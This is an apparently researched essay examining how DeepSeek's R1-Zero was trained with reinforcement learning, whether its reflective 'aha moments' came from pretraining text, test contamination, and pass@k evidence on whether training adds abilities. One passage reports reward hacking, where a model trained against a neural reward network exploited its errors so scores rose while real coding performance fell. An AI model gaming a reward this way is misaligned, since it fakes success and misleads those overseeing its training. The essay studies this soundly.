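R1-Zero's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 73.3% to 75.8% between the two versions, but three other scores did not change: 95.9% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, 50.0% on LiveCodeBench and a rating of 1,444 on the programming site Codeforces. A model trained for 2,400 more steps would be unlikely to repeat all three exactly. DeepSeek may have updated only some of the scores, in which case the published scores for R1-Zero do not all come from the same version of the model.

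### The template and the format reward

DeepSeek placed the same short text before every question. It describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the answer, and it specifies the tags to use. DeepSeek left out any instruction to check the work, reflect or use a particular method, because it wanted to see what would develop without such instructions.

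Even a simple template can affect a base model, which may continue a bare question instead of answering it. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to several base models. With no template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of them to answer, and DeepSeek's template made it answer more often. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another Alibaba model, averaged 38.2% across five mathematics tests with no template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's.

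Because the template also indicates what kind of text to write, R1-Zero did not have to learn from scratch to work through a problem before answering. Human writing contains many passages in which someone does this, and a base model prompted with a description of an assistant thinking "in the mind" will tend to continue in that manner.

The format reward then reinforced the layout. It had the same weight as correctness, so the model could learn the layout even from a question that was too hard for it. If all 16 answers are wrong but 8 of them use the tags properly, those 8 get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. No part of the reward depended on the language or style of the reasoning.

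### The questions and their answers

DeepSeek's supplement describes four collections of reasoning questions, all in Chinese or English:

| Subject | Questions | What they contain | How the program checks an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and contest problems, from regional level to international olympiads | Matches a number, expression or equation |
| Programming | 17,000, perhaps plus 8,000 | Contest problems, and bugs from real software projects | Runs tests |
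| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them in chemistry | Matches the chosen option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers and puzzles from the web, and puzzles that programs generated | Matches an option or number |

People wrote most of these questions for other people to solve. An olympiad problem has a solution that a talented teenager can find in an hour or two, and its author has made sure that the answer is neat. AlphaGo Zero's self-play produced new positions with no such guarantee, and they became harder as the program improved. R1-Zero's questions stayed the same, so it could learn nothing more from a question it had mastered.

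The need for automatic checking also led DeepSeek to leave out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is difficult to determine. R1-Zero therefore practised finding answers and got no reward for making a convincing argument.

Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that a correct guess earns the same reward as a good argument. Random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so 4 correct answers in a group of 16 may be pure luck, yet each would still get an advantage of +1.73. Luck doesn't favour any particular way of reasoning, so this should add noise more than it teaches bad habits.

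The test cases for programs can also contain human work. While preparing its next model, R1, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two contest sites that keep their tests private. It had one of its earlier language models write programs to generate new tests. It then filtered the tests with existing submissions, using correct submissions to remove faulty tests and keeping tests that exposed errors in incorrect submissions.

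### A mismatch in the published numbers

DeepSeek states that the run's 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 epochs, or passes through the full set of questions. At 32 questions per step, the model worked on 10,400 × 32 = 332,800 questions, counting repeats. Dividing by 1.6 gives a set of 208,000 questions.

The published counts are much smaller. The four collections add up to 80,000, or 88,000 if the 8,000 software bugs are separate from the 17,000 programming problems (DeepSeek's table and text differ on this). R1 also trained on 66,000 general questions and 12,000 about avoiding harm, but even with those the total is at most 166,000.

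DeepSeek does not explain the difference. It may have trained R1-Zero on a larger collection than the one it described, or the figure of 1.6 may be wrong. If the published counts are right, the model trained on each question about four times. This would make it somewhat easier to memorise answers to the training questions, though not to the AIME problems DeepSeek used for testing.

Under either count, the questions contain little text. Based on the average lengths DeepSeek gives, the mathematics, science and logic questions total about 13 million tokens, less than a millionth of the pretraining text. Their influence came from determining what earned a reward.

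### What DeepSeek chose not to reward

DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's answers because, during long training, a model tends to find and exploit the network's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek later saw this happen when it used a network to score helpfulness. The scores kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell.

DeepSeek also tried to reward individual steps of reasoning with a process reward model, a network that judges whether each step is sound. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels would have been too slow to collect at scale. Reward hacking was also a danger.

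When DeepSeek gave up on judging individual reasoning steps, it avoided building in a human prior, because a step-by-step judge would have reflected somebody's idea of good reasoning.

### The attempt at tree search

DeepSeek also tried to give a language model the kind of search that AlphaGo Zero had. Its researchers prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps, so that each step could serve as a move in the search tree. They used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model they had already trained, to look for answers to a set of questions. They then trained both models on the results and repeated the process, hoping that each model would improve the other.

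The search did not scale up. The first obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A Go position has at most 362 moves, many illegal or plainly bad, and a game lasts a few hundred moves. A language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens, each with more than 100,000 possibilities. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand from any point, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning and miss better ones.

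The value model was the other obstacle. It guides every step of the search, so its errors spoil the answers that both networks learn from. DeepSeek found it difficult to train one that could judge partial answers finely enough, which had also been a reason against using PPO. AlphaGo Zero could learn its *v* because a Go position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, and the rules settle who won. A partial proof is harder to judge because it may look hopeless and still succeed once its author notices and repairs a mistake.

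DeepSeek published no measurements from these experiments, and it cautions that its failure does not mean the approach cannot work. It found that tree search can still help a finished model answer questions when a value model is already available. But it could not reproduce the cycle in which search and the network improve each other.

That cycle is how AlphaGo Zero improved. R1-Zero's training had no step that produced better answers for the model to copy. Good answers came only from the model's own samples, and when training began, that model had already learned from human text.

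| | AlphaGo Zero | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | DeepSeek-V3-Base, after 14.8 trillion tokens of text |
| Source of tasks | Positions from its own games | Mostly exam, contest and puzzle questions that people wrote |
| Source of reward | The winner under the rules of Go | Reference answers, test cases and a format check |
| What the network learns from | The search's move probabilities and the winner of the game | The score of each answer relative to 15 others |
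| Search | 1,600 simulations per move | None, after a failed attempt |
| Opponent | Itself | None |
| Built-in rules | Legal moves, captures and scoring | A template and tags, but no rules of reasoning |

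## What had the base model already learned from text?

R1-Zero began reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which could already solve about one AIME problem in six. The reflection that DeepSeek admired in R1-Zero may have started as imitation if the pretraining text included people checking their work and changing their minds.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the 14.8 trillion tokens came from ordinary web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, and included a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek did not deliberately add any synthetic data (text that a model generates for use in training). But it noticed many answers by OpenAI's models on the web pages, and it accepts that its base model may have absorbed some of those models' knowledge.

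DeepSeek thinks the base model had seen a lot of worked reasoning because of the mathematics and code in its training text, which undercuts the stronger reading of "independent of human priors".

The OpenAI answers are also an indirect human prior, because OpenAI's models learned from human writing. But the base model probably learned little about reflection from them. DeepSeek's pretraining text ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek describes older models such as GPT-4o as writing out solutions directly and rarely going back over them. So if the base model learned to reflect from text, it probably learned mostly from text written by people.

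People don't often write down their checking and backtracking. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, and found that both were infrequent even there. But the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If one token in a million belonged to such a passage, the training data would have contained 14.8 million tokens of them, slightly more than the total length of the mathematics, science and logic questions in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data.

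Outsiders can't do this count on the real collection because DeepSeek hasn't released it. Peer review contributed to the description above. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used after referees commented. A critique in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, introduced in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, still calls the disclosure opaque.

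DeepSeek's test scores give a rough idea of what the base model had taken from the text:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 77.9 |

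R1-Zero was barely better than its base model on general knowledge and reading, and DeepSeek may have prompted the two models differently, so small gaps mean little. It improved much more at solving hard problems, and the argument about reflection concerns that improvement.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squared both sides twice and reached

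*x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0*

A little later the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a distinct change in the model's reasoning and as evidence of "self-evolution".

The equation is awkward to solve for *x* directly, but it becomes easy if you treat it as a quadratic in *a* and factor it into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0. DeepSeek's excerpt ends before any such idea appears, with the model squaring both sides again, just as it did the first time. The excerpt therefore shows the model starting over, but not whether it had found a new approach.

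DeepSeek also counted words that suggest reflection. Three experts proposed words and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". These words became five to seven times as frequent during training.

People chose the words on the list, so a search for those words can find reflection only in the form they expected. It misses a check written in Chinese, and it wrongly counts "evaluate the integral" as reflection.

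A bigger problem is that R1-Zero's answers were getting longer as the count of these words rose. When Liu and colleagues gave both models the same 500 MATH questions, correct answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, eight times as many. If the count DeepSeek reports is a plain total, it could have risen five to seven times without these words becoming more common per line of text.

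The word "wait" is stronger evidence, because longer answers alone could hardly explain how its frequency changed. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages.

But DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. Before then, an answer that reached 32,768 tokens was cut off, and it received no accuracy reward if it had not yet given a result. Reconsidering was therefore risky in an answer that was already long. Under the new limit, the same answer could finish and receive the reward. The change probably contributed to the spikes, although it can't explain the occasional uses thousands of steps earlier.

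### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Earlier critics had found reflective words in the base models that other groups used to reproduce R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base itself, using DeepSeek's template, and found small "aha moments" in some of its answers. While counting the elements in the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the count. In another answer, it proposed checking for an error and verifying the conditions of the problem.

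A stage direction like "awkward silence" has no use in a calculation, and no one had yet rewarded the model. The phrase must have come from the pretraining text, where people write this way in jokes, scripts and forum posts. A third example is weaker because the model wrote "Aha!" when it proposed using a trigonometric identity, which is a new idea but not a correction.

To measure how common reflection was, Liu and colleagues collected eight answers to each of the 500 questions at each of ten sampling temperatures, or 40,000 answers per model. They searched for 15 terms, such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it gave too many false alarms. Even these terms can appear without reflection. For example, one answer contained the instruction to increase *k* "and check again", which is a step in a procedure. So they also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model,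 to judge each answer, and accepted only cases that both methods identified.

They plotted how many of the 500 questions got at least one reflective answer in eight tries, and described the result for DeepSeek-V3-Base as "a decent amount" of self-reflection. This measure can make a rare behavior look common. If 5% of answers contain reflection, about 34% of questions will have at least one reflective answer among eight.

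The wording differed between model families. "Re-evaluate" and "verify again" appeared often in Qwen2.5's answers but never in the DeepSeek models', while Meta's Llama models tended to use "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining text explain this. The variation would be hard to explain if models invented these phrases because they help with mathematics.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. To see whether this helped, Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. A rising count of reflective words is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning. Reflection may still be useful, because a model may reflect mostly when an attempt is going badly.

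### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many openly released models. They looked at 18 runs of zero RL (reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model) in which the base model almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens.

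| Model after zero RL | MATH accuracy, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, from Mistral-Small-24B | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner, from Qwen3-4B | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

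OLMo-3 is useful because its developers released versions from every stage of training. After the main part of pretraining, the model used "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate jumped to about 4 during mid-training, a later stage on selected text that included the thinking of reasoning models. Reinforcement learning then multiplied the rate, but not when Kou and colleagues trained from the same base using GRPO without a KL penalty.

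None of the 18 runs started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose developers say they added no such traces. R1-Zero may resemble the one exception, General-Reasoner, whose base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. Training made the word more than 100 times as common. At that base model's rate, R1-Zero's roughly 21 billion tokens of practice would have contained about 48,000 uses of "wait", giving training plenty of chances to reinforce it.

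R1-Zero probably inherited the word "wait" from its base model and came to use it commonly through training. The base model could already write "wait", and models that start without that ability almost never gain it through training. The evidence is indirect because Kou and colleagues can identify the stage of training at which the word appeared, but not the particular documents it came from.

### Four habits in two small models

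Gandhi and colleagues studied the habits behind such words and asked whether a base model needs those habits before reinforcement learning can work well. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

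Both models started out poor at the game and received the same 250 steps of training. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four habits in the models' answers:

- **Verification** is checking a result against what the problem requires.
- **Backtracking** is dropping an approach that has failed and trying another.
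- **Subgoal setting** is splitting the problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining** is working back from the target. To reach 75, for example, a player might look for a number that divides it.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama. Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger model, showed them more often than the small Llama but still seldom backtracked, so greater size didn't make up for everything Llama's pretraining lacked.

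This comparison alone can't show that the habits caused Qwen's success, because the two models differ in many other ways. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt Countdown problems using chosen habits, briefly trained Llama to imitate those attempts, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

| What Llama first imitated | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
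|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Attempts showing all four habits | About as high as Qwen's |
| Attempts showing all four habits, but with wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |
| Empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length | About 30% to 35% |

The filler results show that longer answers alone weren't enough. The results with wrong answers are more surprising, because Llama benefited from examples of checking and backtracking even when those examples never reached the target. In the models that had seen all four habits, training then strengthened verification and backtracking, which were useful for Countdown, and weakened the other two.

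Gandhi and colleagues then tried to supply the habits through pretraining instead. They selected mathematical web documents that contained the habits and others that had few of them, and had a Qwen model rewrite both groups in the same format. They trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen at Countdown when trained on the habit-rich text, but improved only a little when trained on the other text.

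This is the most direct evidence that habits in pretraining text affect what reinforcement learning can achieve. Only the text differed, and there was very little of it by pretraining standards. But the experiment covered one game and one small model, and text concentrated at the end of pretraining may have more effect than the same passages scattered among trillions of tokens.

### Other base models

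Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied zero RL to ten base models, using about 8,000 school and competition problems for each. All ten became more accurate. GPT-4o looked for habits like those in the Countdown study, with "enumeration" (trying cases one by one) in place of backward chaining. The models changed in very different ways:

| Base model | Change in habits during training |
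|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Strong from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold |
| Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% of answers |
| Mistral-7B | Few habits at any stage |

Mistral-Small-24B best supports DeepSeek's view. Zeng and colleagues describe its reflection as emerging "from scratch", and nobody had primed it with examples. After training, it would check a solution by substituting it into the original expression, and try another possibility when the check failed.

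Still, training can reinforce a behavior that appears in "nearly 0%" of answers. If 1% of answers included a check, a run of R1-Zero's size, with 512 answers per step, would produce about five such answers at every step. If checking helps them reach the right result, training will make it more common. Reinforcement learning can turn a very rare habit into a normal one, but the habit has to appear at least once before training can reward it.

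Kou and colleagues studied the same trained model and found that it almost never wrote "wait". It had learned to check its work without the word that DeepSeek treated as the sign of an aha moment. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that keywords are only weakly related to reflection, so they used a language model to judge the answers. But Kou and colleagues found that such a judge could show the opposite trends to those human labellers saw. This is a reason for caution about the exact percentages here and in the Countdown study, but less so about Countdown accuracy, which can be measured without a judge.

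Zeng and colleagues also tested the usual approach of imitating worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Conventional solutions improved the model quickly, but it then explored less, finished with lower scores and developed fewer advanced habits. This supports DeepSeek's reason for skipping that stage. Gandhi and colleagues found that Llama did improve after imitating examples, probably because their examples included backtracking and checking, which conventional solutions mostly leave out. Human examples may therefore hold a model back chiefly when they leave out how people solve problems.

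### What mathematical text contributes

Liu and colleagues also changed what a base model had read. They started with Llama-3.2-3B, which was very weak at mathematics, and continued its pretraining on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They gave one version further text in which each question was joined to its answer. All three versions then went through reinforcement learning, and the scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

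| Llama-3.2-3B | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| After extra mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| After mathematical text, then questions with answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The last version started with the lowest score and ended with the highest. A base model may not show what it has learned from text until training teaches it to respond in the right form, so a low starting score doesn't prove that the model learned its mathematics during reinforcement learning.

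Qwen2.5 is an extreme example. When Liu and colleagues gave its base models 500 MATH questions with no template, the models gave an answer, right or wrong, to all of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% without a template, compared with 23.8% when the prompt included four worked examples. Its pretraining included question-and-answer data from a chat model. Liu and colleagues suspect that it was trained on questions and answers joined into one text, which may have had an effect similar to supervised fine-tuning.

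In the study by Kou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 16.9% to 76.0% on the 500 MATH problems. Liu and colleagues had measured 69.0% on the same problems with no template and before any reinforcement learning. The two groups used different sampling settings, but most of the gain seems to have come from recovering an ability that the prompt had hidden.

DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the base models to answer a bare question, and Liu and colleagues called it "a nearly pure base model". The word "zero" therefore fits R1-Zero better than it fits many of the Qwen-based models that followed.

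### DeepSeek's control experiment

DeepSeek anticipated one form of this objection. By late 2024, the web might have contained long chains of thought from reasoning models, and a base model that had seen them could simply be copying. DeepSeek therefore repeated its method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it had these scores:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
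|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct (Alibaba's instruction-tuned version) | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero (DeepSeek's version) | 22.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | not given |

This experiment shows that zero RL does not need a base model that has seen o1-style reasoning, because Qwen2-Math-7B can't have learned from o1's output. The AIME 2025 result is also useful because the base model was released before those problems existed.

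The experiment doesn't rule out human text as the source. People had been posting worked solutions, corrections and second thoughts online for decades before August 2024. Qwen2-Math-7B could also have learned from the output of older language models. DeepSeek compared its model with an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B but gave no score for the base model, so the table doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added. DeepSeek also didn't report how often the trained model checked its work or wrote "wait". The scores are evidence that the method works without o1's help, but they don't show much about where any particular habit came from.

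DeepSeek's early failures suggest that the results depended on the base model. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers became longer, they tended to repeat themselves. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large model. Size probably matters, but Qwen2-Math-7B also has 7 billion weights and reached 22.3%. Presumably its mathematical pretraining partly made up for its small size.

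### Had the model seen the test?

A base model can learn test answers as well as habits from its training text. DeepSeek's filter looked for runs of ten words or symbols shared with test questions, so it would miss a question that had been translated or reworded every few words. DeepSeek warns that tests released before 2024 may be contaminated for this reason.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* how serious such contamination can be in Qwen2.5. They gave models the first part of a test problem and asked for the rest. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it with the exact original wording, "2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question.

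This table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version (100 problems) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen did well on the older tests but got nothing right on the two newest. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH problems, against 2.4% for Llama. Since it answered those problems without the full question, it had almost certainly memorized them.

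Reinforcement learning can improve Qwen even without contamination. Wu and colleagues also generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and training with correct rewards produced steady gains. But contamination makes Qwen's scores on the older tests unreliable, including many of those from attempts to reproduce R1-Zero. It matters less for the Countdown result, and hardly at all for how often a model writes "wait".

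Wu and colleagues tested only Qwen and Llama models, so their results don't show that DeepSeek-V3-Base had memorised AIME 2024. Scores from 2025 suggest that memorisation played a small part at most. DeepSeek-R1, which started from the same base model, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 75% on a 2025 AIME exam. That drop of about five points is close to those of the two Qwen2-Math models, which were about three and four points, and the 2025 problems may have been a little harder. R1-Zero's high score on the 2024 Chinese olympiad also suggests that memorisation played little part.

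Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the *Nature* paper, takes the stricter view in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that no fixed set of problems can show whether a model is reasoning or remembering. Testing on new contests only partly answers this objection, because a new problem can resemble an old one whose solution the model has seen.

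The filter was also meant to keep test questions out of the base model's training data, not the questions that R1-Zero later trained on. R1-Zero's mathematics questions came from competitions held before 2023, and solutions to many of them had probably been online for years when DeepSeek collected its web pages. R1-Zero may therefore have earned some of its rewards on problems whose solutions were already in its base model's training data.

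## Did the training add abilities or select among existing ones?

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond DeepSeek-V3-Base, or the base model could already solve most of the AIME problems occasionally and training made it solve them routinely. Testing one answer per problem can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that solves a problem once in 50 tries will usually fail a single try, just like a model that never solves it.

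### Giving the base model more attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

Researchers don't know *p*, so they sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and work out the chance that a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them:

*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*

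*C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, its chance is 60% on 80% of the problems and zero on the rest.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
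|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 8 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer. But after training, one problem in five has gone from rarely solved to never solved, and the base model overtakes the trained one at about 80 attempts. A crossing like this shows that a model's score on one attempt is a poor guide to which problems it can solve at all. It doesn't prove that training added nothing, since a model can gain some problems while losing more.

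Pass@k is a poor measure of practical usefulness, because someone with 256 answers still has to find the right one. Finding it is easy for a programming problem with good tests but hard for most of mathematics.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used six zero RL models. Four came from SimpleRL-Zoo (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B). The other two were Oat-Zero, which Liu and colleagues had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and DAPO-32B, trained from Qwen2.5-32B with a variant of GRPO called DAPO. They ran six mathematics tests, with *k* up to 128 on the larger tests and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

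The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B led their base models by nearly 30 points with one attempt but lost that lead as attempts increased. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although those runs started from instruction-tuned models.

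They also listed which AIME problems Qwen2.5-7B could solve before and after training. The base model solved 23 of the 30 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a different trained model failed four that its starting model could solve and solved one that its starting model could not.

To see how this develops, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it along the way:

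| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | MATH (500 problems), pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 95.4% |

Accuracy on one attempt more than quadrupled, while the share of problems the model could solve given many attempts fell by about three percentage points. On MATH, the model did slightly better than its base at large *k* after 150 training steps, and so did models that the researchers trained with five other algorithms. The researchers' claim that base models consistently do better at large *k* is therefore a little too strong even for their own results.

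Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. The comparison covers only two problems, and perplexity could easily miss a new idea, because a solution can depend on one unlikely step among many ordinary ones. If one token in a 1,000-token answer had a probability of one in a million, it would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

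By contrast, when DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to copy answers written by R1, the resulting model beat its base at every *k* that Yue and colleagues tested. So the limit they found doesn't come from the size of the network. This result also counts against DeepSeek's argument that examples cap a model's performance, at least when the examples come from a much stronger model.

### R1-Zero has not had this test

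Yue and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, and nobody appears to have published a pass@k curve comparing it with DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek did report a majority-vote score of 86.7% for R1-Zero on AIME 2024. If the most common answer to a problem is right, at least one answer is right, so R1-Zero's pass@k is at least 86.7% for the number of answers DeepSeek sampled. To match that with the same number of answers, the base model would have to solve 26 of the 30 problems at least once.

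The missing experiment would be small by DeepSeek's standards. Sampling 1,024 answers to each AIME problem from each model would produce 61,440, about 1% of the number R1-Zero generated during training.

The closest available substitute is Magistral Medium, a reasoning model that Mistral trained with reinforcement learning alone, without imitating any existing reasoning model. Mistral reported a gain of nearly 50% on AIME 2024 with one attempt. In a preliminary experiment presented at NeurIPS, Yue and colleagues found that their conclusion held for this model too. This makes the effect less likely to be peculiar to small models, but Magistral Medium is only one model, and its starting point and training recipe differ from R1-Zero's.

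### What the objective permits

Some of the dispute concerns whether this kind of training could add abilities even in principle. GRPO tries to raise rewards while staying close to a reference model. If the reference is fixed and the optimisation is perfect, the best policy is

*π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z*

Here *π_ref(y)* is the reference model's probability of writing answer *y*, *r(y)* is the reward, *β* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however large its reward. Taken literally, the formula means that training can only reweight answers the reference model could already give.

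This restriction is much weaker than it sounds. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's final calculation gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite answer has some chance of appearing, including proofs nobody has found yet.

The penalty isn't much of a limit either. With a reward of 1 and DeepSeek's *β* of 0.001, the formula multiplies the probability of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, before rescaling by *Z*. Even if the base model's chance of a correct answer were 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, the ideal policy would answer correctly almost every time. DeepSeek also regularly replaced the reference model, which loosened the constraint further.

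Real runs stop far from this ideal, where a small penalty can matter. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with the same coefficient of 0.001, accuracy on one attempt barely changed but pass@128 fell considerably. The drop is surprising because one might expect a penalty for moving away from the base model to preserve its range of solutions.

Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal policy also multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1, so pass@k can never fall. The losses in the experiments must therefore occur because real training, unlike the ideal policy, learns from a few samples and uses the same weights for every question.

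### Only sampled answers can earn a reward

Under GRPO, R1-Zero learned nothing about accuracy from a question if all 16 of its answers were wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of *G* answers contains both successes and failures:

*1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ*

For small *p*, this is roughly *G* times *p*. By DeepSeek's count, R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times, which gives about 26 attempts per question. If the model's chance of answering a question correctly stayed at one in 1,000, it would have less than a 3% chance of ever earning an accuracy reward on that question. The published question counts suggest four passes, which would make the chance about 6%.

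In practice, this limits what R1-Zero could learn, and the limit depends on the base model, which determines which answers appear first. Yue and colleagues therefore call pretraining a "double-edged sword." It makes it possible to find rewards in an enormous space of texts, but it also keeps exploration close to what the model already tends to write.

However, the model's chance of solving a hard question doesn't have to stay at one in 1,000. The model uses the same weights for every question, so practice on easier ones can raise that chance before the hard one comes up again. Only experiments can show whether this happens often enough to matter, because it can't be derived from the formula for the ideal policy.

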